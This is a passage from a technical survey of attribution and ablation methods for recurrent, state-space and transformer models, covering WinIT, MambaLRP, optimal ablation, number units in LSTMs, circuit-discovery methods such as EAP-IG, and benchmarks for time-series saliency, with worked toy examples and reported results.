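Here i(a…b) is the change in the output at step b when generated values replace all the feature's readings from step a to step b. The generator uses only data from before the replaced stretch, so later readings can't be used to infer the missing ones. If a spike at step 5 changes the output at step 7, replacing steps 5 to 7 removes the effect but replacing only steps 6 and 7 does not, so step 5 gets the credit. Step 4 gets none, because replacing steps 4 to 7 has the same effect as replacing steps 5 to 7. A reading's final score is its average over a window of later outputs.

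When these differences cover the whole series, they add up to the effect of replacing all of it, so WinIT has a kind of completeness for each output. But when two entries are redundant, as x_1 and x_3 are in sequence A of the toy network, it scores the earlier one higher. With zeros as replacements, i(1…3) is 1, while i(2…3) and i(3…3) are both 0, so the scores of x_1, x_2 and x_3 for the last output are 1, 0 and 0.

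Leung and colleagues tested the methods on series in which the first spike in one feature changes the correct label, either at once or two steps later. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a method always ranks the responsible entry first:

| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later |
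| --- | --- | --- |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| IG | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Ablation with random values | 0.187 | 0.005 |

FIT collapsed because of its formula. Ablation probably scored low on delayed effects because of which output the researchers measured. Replacing the spike and checking the output two steps later should reveal its effect. IG did better than its score suggests. It ranked the responsible entry about third on average because it also marked later spikes in the same series. WinIT needs a window long enough to include the delay, and its results improved sharply once the window reached three steps.

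On hospital records, IG marked mostly recent readings as important, while the readings WinIT marked were spread more evenly over the 48 hours. Leung and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients are the likely cause of IG's pattern. But Sood and Craven found a similar emphasis on recent readings without using gradients, in an LSTM trained on the same hospital database, so part of IG's pattern may reflect which readings such networks use.

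The generated values can also lead FIT and WinIT to miss an input that the model uses, as the forecasting example showed.

### State-space models

Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, is built on the selective state-space model, which Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write as

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t, y_t = C_t·h_t

The network calculates A_t, B_t and C_t from the current input. A_t acts like an LSTM's forget gate and B_t like its input gate. With these values held fixed, x_t affects the final state through the product A_T·…·A_(t+1)·B_t, so the influence of early inputs decays or persists as it does in an LSTM's cell state.

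Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution methods on Mamba language models of three sizes and on one image model. They removed inputs in order of score, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two output curves. Random scores give a gap near 0. For the largest model on film reviews, the gap was −0.04 for gradient × input, 0.32 for IG and 1.16 for the researchers' own method, MambaLRP. IG did better than gradient × input in all 13 combinations of model and dataset, and MambaLRP did better than both.

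MambaLRP passes scores back through the network while treating A_t, B_t and C_t as constants. This brings the sum of the scores closer to the output, but an input gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. The alarm in the earlier example only opened a gate, so such a rule would give it a score of zero.

The same researchers used MambaLRP to see how far back the important tokens (words or parts of words) were in texts up to 8,192 tokens long. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from every part of the text. When the model completed an album's release date as 1972, the high-scoring tokens included dates much earlier in the passage, so scores in a recurrent network don't have to fade with distance.

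IG's results on these networks depend heavily on the baseline. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested IG on VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. In a similar removal test on 1,000 images, IG scored 0.42 with an image of average colour as the baseline and 2.54 when averaged over four noise baselines. Their method, which compares the network's internal values for an image and a baseline, scored 4.16. It does give credit for the gates, and its scores add up to the change in output.

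That total does not determine how credit is divided over time. Kakati and Puhan carry scores back through the state by multiplying them by the average of A_t at the baseline and A_t at the input. Using only the baseline's A_t also gives complete scores, but the rank correlation between the two maps was only 0.54. The scores also did not predict the effect of ablating the network's memory. With noise baselines, memory received 30% of the credit for the output's rise above the baseline, but stopping the network from carrying changes forward raised the output further, by 29% of that rise.

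## Scoring hidden units inside a network

Attribution methods can also score the parts of a network between its inputs and its output, such as one component of an LSTM's hidden state, a whole layer, or the connection between two layers. Researchers calculate these scores to find out where in a network a particular calculation takes place. Ablation works much as it does for inputs. The user runs the network, overwrites a unit's activation (the number it passes on), lets the rest of the network continue, and measures what changes.

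### What to put in a unit's place

An ablated unit needs a replacement value, just as an absent input needs a baseline. There are four common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a dataset.
- **Resampled ablation** uses the activation from another example, drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that changes the network's outputs least.

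Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the optimal constant as

a* = argmin_a E[L(F_a(x), F(x))]

where F_a(x) is the output with the activation fixed at a, and L is the loss measured against the network's own original output. There is no general formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The toy network's last hidden state, h_3, is 2 for sequence A and 0 for sequence B. Ablating it gives these results:

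| Ablation of h_3 | Replacement | Output for A (originally 1) | Output for B (originally 0) | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resampled | 2 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of the information the unit carried, from spoofing, which is the harm from false information in the replacement. Setting h_3 to zero removes the information that the input was A, but it also makes the network treat every input as B. Replacing h_3 with the optimal constant leaves the output undecided, so the resulting score of 0.25 reflects deletion alone. The other 0.25 in the score from zeroing h_3 comes from spoofing.

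Spoofing can account for most of a component's score in a real network. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". They ablated its attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11% of the zero-ablation score, 18% of the resampled score and 33% of the mean-ablation score. By definition, the optimal-ablation score can't be higher than the other three, but the definition doesn't require so large a gap.

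The choice of dataset still matters. If the toy dataset contained only A, h_3 would never vary, so mean, resampled and optimal ablation would all give it a score of 0, while zero ablation would give it a score of 1.

### One time step or all of them

In a recurrent network the same unit is active at every time step, so the user must also decide when to ablate it. These are the options for sequence A in the toy network:

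| Ablation of the hidden state | h_1, h_2, h_3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Zero after step 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Zero after step 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Zero after step 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Zero after every step | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Erase the old state before each update | 4, 0, 1 | 1 |

Zeroing the state after step 2 has no effect because x_3 alone brings the output to its cap. Zeroing it after step 3 leaves no time for new input. In the last row, the hidden state works normally within each step but carries nothing over between steps. This tests the network's memory, whereas zeroing the state after every step also blocks the current input.

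Large models show the same pattern. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers several times, which makes them recurrent in depth. In a model called Ouro, removing the hidden-state direction that represents a single concept in the second loop alone did not make any correct answer wrong, because later loops rebuilt the missing content. Removing ten directions at once did change answers. In another model, Huginn, ablating only the last window of loops had the same effect as ablating every window, with 17 of 28 correct answers surviving in both cases.

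### Two units that carry grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) give the clearest example of single-unit ablation in an LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used a network with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They tested whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, for example "greets" rather than "greet" after "the boy near the cars". To do this, the network must retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes the plural "cars".

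Lakretz and colleagues fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn. Two of them, numbered 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Type of sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
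| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the noun between the subject and the verb has the opposite number, removing the relevant unit lowers accuracy to about 50%, or chance.

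As this role requires, the input gate of unit 988 opens for a singular subject and then largely closes, while the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. It has unusually strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their input gates, so it keeps the number stored until the verb.

Ablating any single unit did little harm when the subject and verb were close together. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun, and ablating all ten lowered accuracy on these easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. Testing only short sentences, one unit at a time, would therefore have revealed no number units. On sentences from real text, zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had little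 effect, so testing only those sentences would not have revealed both units.

Some of the damage may be spoofing. Unit 988 stores a singular subject as a negative value and takes in little for a plural one, so a zero may act more like a signal for "plural" than like missing information. That would help explain why zeroing the unit harms only singular sentences. Lakretz and colleagues did not try other replacement values, but the evidence from the gates and weights doesn't depend on the replacement value.

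### Plans in a Sokoban network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ablated the memory of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board. The researchers inspected the channels and labelled 59 of them "path channels", which are active on squares where a box or the player will later move in a certain direction.

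To test the labels, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels, as in the last row of the toy network's table. The channel could still take part in short calculations but could no longer hold a plan over several moves.

| Channels ablated | Drop in puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
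| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels ablated, because ablating 59 would probably do more harm than ablating 37, regardless of what they contained. When equal numbers are ablated, the path channels still matter about four times as much.

However, the 37 other channels also matter. Eight of them represent the next move, and when Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote these eight to make the player move differently, they succeeded about 99% of the time. Erasing the memory of such a channel does little damage because the network recomputes the next move at every step. The 10.5% therefore measures only how much the network relies on the 37 channels for memory.

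The researchers also ablated connections. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, the channels for "down" and "right" normally suppress each other until only one route remains active. When the researchers set the weights between those channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This shows what the connections do more precisely than a drop in the number of puzzles solved could.

### When other parts compensate

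A unit can have a small ablation score because other parts of the network contribute more when it is removed. This differs from the redundancy in the toy network, where x_3 adds the same amount to h_3 whether or not x_1 is present.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The output is y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals u, and f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 changes f from 0 to u, so y is still u. The ablation score of x is therefore 0, although x supplied the whole output in the intact network.

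McGrath and colleagues found partial versions of this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next word. They could therefore measure a layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the top word's score. They compared this with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with one from another prompt, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

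For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also disturbs everything downstream. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which usually lower the top word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly added 10 to a word's score would lower the score by only about 3.

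Researchers had suspected that dropout, which switches off random units during training, taught networks to keep backups. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation. Two later studies point to simpler causes:

- Transformers rescale the running total before using it. If an ablation shrinks the total by 10%, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect by ablating a head in the last layer of a small model, where no other part could respond.
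- Layers partly cancel each other even when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it added, and reverses more when that layer adds more. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the correction that would have followed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern but does have backup heads, so corrections of this kind are not the only cause.

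One way to find backups is to ablate the main parts first, then look for other parts whose ablation scores have risen. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes this kind of search to Gong and colleagues.

### Large effects without a specific function

A large ablation score does not show what a unit does. Zeroing h_3 in the toy network sets the output to 0 for every sequence because everything passes through h_3. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. All later layers depend on the output of those layers, so a large total effect is weak evidence of the early layers' role in recalling a particular fact.

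A unit can also be necessary for storing information that it doesn't hold itself. Lakretz and colleagues identified a group of units, including unit 1150, that track sentence structure. Ablating the group lowered accuracy on most sentences with a noun between subject and verb, probably because the gates of the units that store grammatical number no longer opened and closed at the right times. Someone with only the ablation scores might have concluded that the group itself stored grammatical number.

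When ablating a unit lowers performance, a selective drop is better evidence of the unit's function than a large one. The evidence for units 776 and 988 is strong because ablating either one impairs performance on only one grammatical number, and because each unit's gates and weights suggest the same role as its ablation does.

### Integrated gradients for hidden units

Integrated gradients (IG) can score hidden units too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit h as the share of the inputs' IG scores that passes through it:

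Cond(h) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂x_i dα

As before, the inputs move in a straight line from the baseline x' to x. The formula multiplies each input's effect on h by h's effect on the output, then adds up the results. At each point on the path, this equals the slope of the output with respect to h times how fast h is changing there.

For sequence A with a baseline of zeros, h_2 rises steadily from 0 to 2. The output's slope with respect to h_2 is 0.5 until the output reaches its cap at the halfway point, and 0 afterwards. h_2 rises by 1 before the cap, so its conductance is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for h_1 and 1 for h_3. Zeroing h_2 had no effect, so its ablation score is 0 even though its conductance is 0.5. IG and ablation differ in the same way for x_1.

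The conductances of a single layer add up to the change in output, because all the information passes through that layer. In a recurrent network, new inputs arrive after each step, so the sum at a given step also has to include the inputs that arrive later. At step 2, the sum is 0.5 for h_2 plus 0.5 for x_3, which equals 1. Adding the conductances of h_1, h_2 and h_3 would give 2, because it counts the same contribution several times as it moves through the network.

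*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that conductance equals path-integrated gradients calculated on the hidden layer. Software therefore needs only the layer's activations and gradients at each point on the path, not the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with zero ablation on an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) and ablated them one at a time. The ablation scores had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation × gradient, which uses only the slope at the input. They argue that this test favours the simpler method because removing one filter among thousands is a small change, which can be predicted from a local slope. That is plausible,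 but it also means that conductance may not be needed to predict the effect of removing one filter.

Conductance did better at finding filters that matter together. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters out of 5,484 changed the network's prediction. In a separate test, classifiers trained on only five filters reached 69% accuracy with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with those chosen by activation × gradient.

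### Approximating thousands of ablations

Researchers who study transformers often look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that is enough to perform a task. They usually test each connection by activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces the connection's value with its value from a similar input that has a different answer. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", for example, they run it on "The keys on the cabinet" but give one connection the value it has for "The key on the cabinet". GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and testing each one requires a separate forward pass.

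Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from slopes. For a connection from part u to part v, the estimated change in loss is

(z'_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v

where z_u is u's output for the original input and z'_u its output for the altered one. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. But a slope measured at the original input can be close to zero even if the connection matters, as in the toy network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects.

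In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the single slope with an average of slopes at different blends of the two input sentences, as IG does. Their method, EAP-IG, needs only five blends, so it still takes a handful of passes instead of tens of thousands.

EAP-IG differs from conductance because it multiplies the average slope by the total change in u, while conductance multiplies the slope at each point by the change in u there. Suppose u = x², the output is u², and x rises from 0 to 1. Both u and the output rise by 1. Conductance gives u a score of 1, but the average slope is 2/3, so EAP-IG gives 2/3. EAP-IG scores therefore don't satisfy completeness in general.

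Hanna and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They patched every connection outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. EAP-IG did at least as well as plain attribution patching on all six tasks. It avoided the plain method's failure on subject–verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits were useless until they included 1,000 connections. But on the sentences about Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while exact patching passed 80%.

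Surprisingly, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the exact effects with less error than the plain method. Its scores correlated better with those effects, and it better identified the 50 or so most important connections, but it ranked the full set less accurately.

The toy network suggests how a less accurate estimate can produce a better circuit. With A as the original input and B as the altered one, patching either the connection from h_2 to h_3 or the one from x_3 to h_3 alone leaves the output at 1, so both have an exact effect of 0. A circuit built from exact scores would leave both out, and its output would be 0. The EAP-IG formula gives each connection a score of magnitude 0.5, so a circuit built from its scores would include both.

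### How the approximation fares in benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared circuit-finding methods on four language models. One of their measures is the average gap between a circuit's preference for the correct answer and the full model's, over circuits of many sizes. A gap of 0 is best:

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
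| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow to run |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

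They conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average, but its lead over plain attribution patching is small on this measure. The gap averages 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for the plain method over all eleven pairs of model and task. Without one pair, the Mary and John sentences on Qwen-2.5, the plain method would be slightly ahead.

EAP-IG's advantage is clearer on the benchmark's other measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores for EAP-IG than for the plain method on all eleven pairs. But scores on this measure can exceed 1, and EAP-IG scored 3.20 on one pair. A circuit can score that high only by favouring the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, so a high score doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

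In the shared task, other teams tried to improve on these results. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and a pruning method, which reduced the gap for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions from 0.08 to 0.04. Another team found that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores in some data samples and negative scores in others. Their method, which filters out such connections, mostly matched or beat EAP-IG, but its gap for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

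Later tests have been less favourable to EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC, a slower method that actually patches connections and removes them one after another. In four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% at the same size and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to perform comparably. ACDC tests each connection after removing others, so it can detect when a backup has become necessary.

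*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also accounts for interactions, by learning scores from ablations of many parts together. On twelve model-task pairs, its circuits did better on a summary measure than circuits chosen by the exact effect of each part alone. This supports the view that scoring parts separately is a weakness even when the scores are exact.

The circuits also depend on the data and on the replacement values. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), EAP-IG finds noticeably different circuits from different samples of the same dataset. Better approximation would not entirely fix this, because *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that even exact effects vary from one input to the next. In a test in *CircuitKIT* (2026), an EAP-IG circuit with 70% of a model's parts scored 1.00, fully preserving the model's performance,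 when the other parts took values from an altered input, but only 0.35 when those parts were set to zero.

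## Experiments that compare the methods on sequential models

Nobody knows the correct score for each entry of a real sequence, so experiments must test scores indirectly. Most aim to measure faithfulness, which here means how well the scores reflect what the network uses. Each kind of test depends on its own assumptions, and the same scores can pass one test and fail another.

### How researchers test scores

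In a planted-signal test, researchers add a pattern to certain entries of artificial data, train a network to detect it, and check whether those entries get the highest scores. Precision is the share of high-scoring entries that were planted, and recall is the share of planted entries that score high. The test assumes that the network uses all of the planted entries and nothing else, which *TIMING* points out is not guaranteed. The network min(1, x_1), for example, ignores x_3, so x_3 should score zero even though it also identifies the toy sequences. The shape of the pattern can also favour one method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which proposes scoring blocks of features and time steps, acknowledges that its block-shaped test signals may favour its own method.

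A masking test, which also works on real data, replaces the highest-scored entries, often with zeros or averages, and measures how far the output or accuracy falls. This fall is the scores' comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency is the fall when the test keeps only the highest-scored entries and replaces the rest, so a low value is good. The two measures can conflict when entries are redundant. In sequence A of the toy network, x_1 and x_3 can each replace the other, so comprehensiveness makes x_1 look irrelevant even though sufficiency suggests that the network needs no other entry.

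The values that replace masked inputs also affect the comparison. Integrated gradients (IG) and ablation agree in linear networks, so a test that masks with zeros can favour IG with a zero baseline over methods with other baselines. *GRAIL* (2026) scores every method with both neutral replacements, which may look unlike the data, and generated ones, which resemble it.

Masked sequences often differ from the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason rather than because important entries are missing. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, credit this objection to Sara Hooker and colleagues, who proposed removing the highest-scored entries and then training a new network on what is left. In this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a large loss of accuracy supports the scores.

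ROAR has the same limitation as leaving out a feature and retraining (LOCO), because the retrained network can use substitutes for the removed inputs. The positions of the removed entries can also reveal the class. If a method marks early entries as important in one class and late entries in the other, the retrained network can tell the classes apart by where the zeros are, whatever values remain.

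In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) train only one extra network. Network A is trained on complete sequences and supplies the scores. Network B has the same architecture, but each time step has a 5% chance of being blank during its training. The researchers then mask 5% of the steps and measure how B's output changes, so B was trained on inputs with about that many gaps.

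This assumes that A and B use the same inputs, but B's training makes that less likely. Suppose A computes min(1, x_1). B is trained on some examples in which x_1 is missing, so it can learn to use x_3 instead. Masking x_1 would then hardly change B's output, and a correct high score for x_1 in A would look like a mistake.

### The right time steps but the wrong features

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues combined planted signals with masking. Its 70 datasets came from combining ten designs, most with a planted block of entries, with seven ways of generating the background. The artificial sequences had 50 features and 50 time steps, and the researchers usually added 1 to the planted entries in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the sequence.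 They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

The researchers compared ten attribution methods, including gradient scores, integrated gradients, ablation and permutation. Their permutation method shuffled a feature within a batch of examples and recorded the change in each output, whereas permutation importance usually measures the rise in the loss. As a control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

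The masking test took the entries that held a given percentage of the total score and replaced them with new draws from the background process. It used a percentage of the total score because scores fell so steeply that entries with neighbouring ranks could have very different values. For the LSTM, accuracy fell about as fast with the shuffled scores as with the real ones. For the TCN, gradient scores and a smoothed version of them lowered accuracy fastest on all datasets. However, the methods that lowered accuracy fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall, so the two tests gave conflicting results.

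Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features. If one feature at a step got a high score, nearly all the others at that step did too. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the whole grid to an ordinary convolutional network as if it were an image, or joined all the entries into a single long series. They concluded that the methods fail when a network treats time and features as separate dimensions, but they did not give a mathematical explanation.

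The low recall counts less against the methods because the networks did not need most of the signal. In the designs with a normal-sized block, more than 35% of the 2,500 entries carried the signal. If the background is independent noise with a variance of 1, the average of just 16 planted entries is +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. This average separates the classes with an error rate of about 0.003%, so a network could ignore more than 850 planted entries. The same redundancy could explain why masking the LSTM's top entries had so little effect. It doesn't explain the low precision, since entries outside the block carry no information about the class.

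The replacement values also only partly solve the off-distribution problem. Each new value looks like ordinary background, but the training data contains no sequences whose block is half signal and half noise.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested IG, ablation and the same output-based permutation on real data. They took series with a single feature, such as electricity demand and heartbeats, and put each one in a grid with three columns of random noise. They also added noise after the series, on both sides of it or before it, so that the series appeared early, in the middle or late. They trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on all three versions.

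Moving a series should not change which of its readings matter most. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the range over five datasets:

| Network | Permutation | Ablation | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| TCN | 0.00 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
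| Transformer | 0.04 to 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

The LSTM's scores look excellent by this measure, but Balestra and colleagues explain that they were consistent only because all three methods gave the highest scores to the last time steps. Later readings therefore outranked earlier ones wherever the series was.

The real series fills 15% of the grid, so random scores should have a recall of about 15% if the test selects as many entries as there are real readings. For series placed early, ablation found 75–95% of the real readings in the transformer but only 7–63% in the LSTM. IG found 17–39% in the transformer and 17–38% in the LSTM. Ablation therefore located the signal well in the transformer, although its ranking within the signal changed from one position to the next.

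The published recall values for the middle and late positions may be unreliable. They are identical to three decimals for every dataset, network and method, which suggests a copying error. If the LSTM's scores are in fact concentrated at the end, recall should be high for a late series, but the table gives 0.000 for permutation on the electricity-demand data.

### Temporal saliency rescaling and WinTSR

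Since the methods in the 2020 benchmark found time steps more reliably than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method:

1. Score every entry with the chosen method.
2. Set all the features at one time step to zero, score the sequence again, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. The total is the step's time relevance. Do this for every step.
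3. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the scores in the same way. The total is the feature relevance.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the entry's score. Entries at the remaining steps score zero.

The procedure measures changes in the scores rather than in the output, so its results depend heavily on the underlying method. In a linear network, the slopes do not change with the input values, so the rescaled gradient scores are all zero. With IG, the procedure can handle redundant inputs. In sequence A, IG with a zero baseline gives the three inputs scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Setting x_1 to zero moves the whole score of 1 to x_3, a total change of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Setting x_3 to zero moves it to x_1, which is also a total change of 1, and setting x_2 to zero changes nothing, so the rescaled scores are 1, 0 and 1.

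On the TCN with gradient scores, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a block whose position varied between sequences. For other architectures, the researchers show example maps that are clearer after rescaling. Rescaling did not improve the smoothed gradient method.

Rescaling takes a lot of computation. For 50 steps and 50 features, it can take 50 + 2,500 = 2,550 extra score calculations, and with IG each of these requires many gradients. A threshold that excludes 90% of the steps reduces the number to 300. A version that removes each feature from the whole sequence at once needs only 100.

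*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) reduces the computation by measuring changes in the output instead. It scores each entry by multiplying the effect of replacing everything at that time step by the effect of replacing the entry alone. Both factors are ablation scores, so WinTSR misses redundant entries, as ablation does. In sequence A, with zeros as replacements, every WinTSR score is 0.

Islam and Fox compared 11 methods on five networks, including the recurrent SegRNN. The tasks were forecasting electricity use and road traffic, and predicting deaths in hospital. They masked the top 5–15% of entries with random values and ranked the methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. WinTSR came first on all three datasets, and plain ablation came second. IG came sixth, fourth and eighth, and permutation came tenth, seventh and seventh.

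The test favors ablation and WinTSR because it resembles how they calculate scores. Both methods replace entries with random values and measure the change in output, and the test does the same to groups of entries. Their better results show that single replacements predict the effect of group replacements fairly well on these networks, but they don't show that IG divides credit among entries incorrectly.

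### Positive and negative effects that cancel

Masking several entries at once can penalise accurate scores. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that this has made IG look worse than it is on time series. For example, the function F = x_1 − x_2 + 0.2·x_3 + 0.2·x_4 outputs 0.4 when all entries are 1. Accurate scores rank x_1 and x_2 first, but setting both to zero leaves the output at 0.4. A bad method that ranks x_3 and x_4 first scores better on the test, because setting those two to zero lowers the output to 0.

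*TIMING* proposes removing the entries one at a time, from the highest absolute score down, and adding up the changes along the way:

CPD = Σ_k |F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))|

Here x_k is the input after k removals. For a classifier, the formula also sums the changes over all classes. The name stands for cumulative prediction difference. In the example, the accurate ranking gets |0.4 − (−0.6)| + |−0.6 − 0.4| = 2, and the bad ranking gets 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A companion measure removes the lowest-scored entries first and should stay small.

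The researchers showed how much the signs of IG scores matter with a one-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU) that predicts deaths in intensive care. They masked 10% of the entries at once and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same. This share was 97.4% when they ranked entries by the absolute value of their IG scores, and 85.5% when they ranked them by signed value, so that the masked entries all pushed the output in one direction. The best of three recent methods designed for time series left 93.0% of predictions unchanged, so ranking by signed value moved IG from behind that method to ahead of it.

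With 50 removals and zeros as replacements, the cumulative measure gave 0.342 for IG, 0.204 for that rival method and 0.016 for ablation. *TIMING* acknowledges that removing positive and negative entries alternately can inflate this measure. If the output levels off at both ends of its range, removing one positive entry after another soon stops changing it, whereas alternating keeps moving it up and down.

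The paper also proposes a new version of IG. Ordinary IG scales all time steps up from zero together, which preserves the relations between them. The new version keeps some randomly chosen segments at their actual values while the rest rise from zero, then averages over many choices of segments. This version no longer satisfies completeness. On the hospital data, it improved the cumulative measure from 0.342 to 0.366 with zeros as replacements, but only from 0.172 to 0.177 with averages, a gain smaller than the standard error of 0.011. On sensor data from boilers, it more than doubled the measure with zeros, from 0.752 to 1.578.

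### Retraining on the highest-ranked inputs

Hosp (2025), in *DeepACTIF*, tested attribution methods on LSTMs that estimate how far away a person is looking from recordings of their eye movements. For each method, Hosp ranked the features, kept the top 10–40%, retrained the network on those alone and measured its error on a person left out of the training data. The table gives the average error over three datasets:

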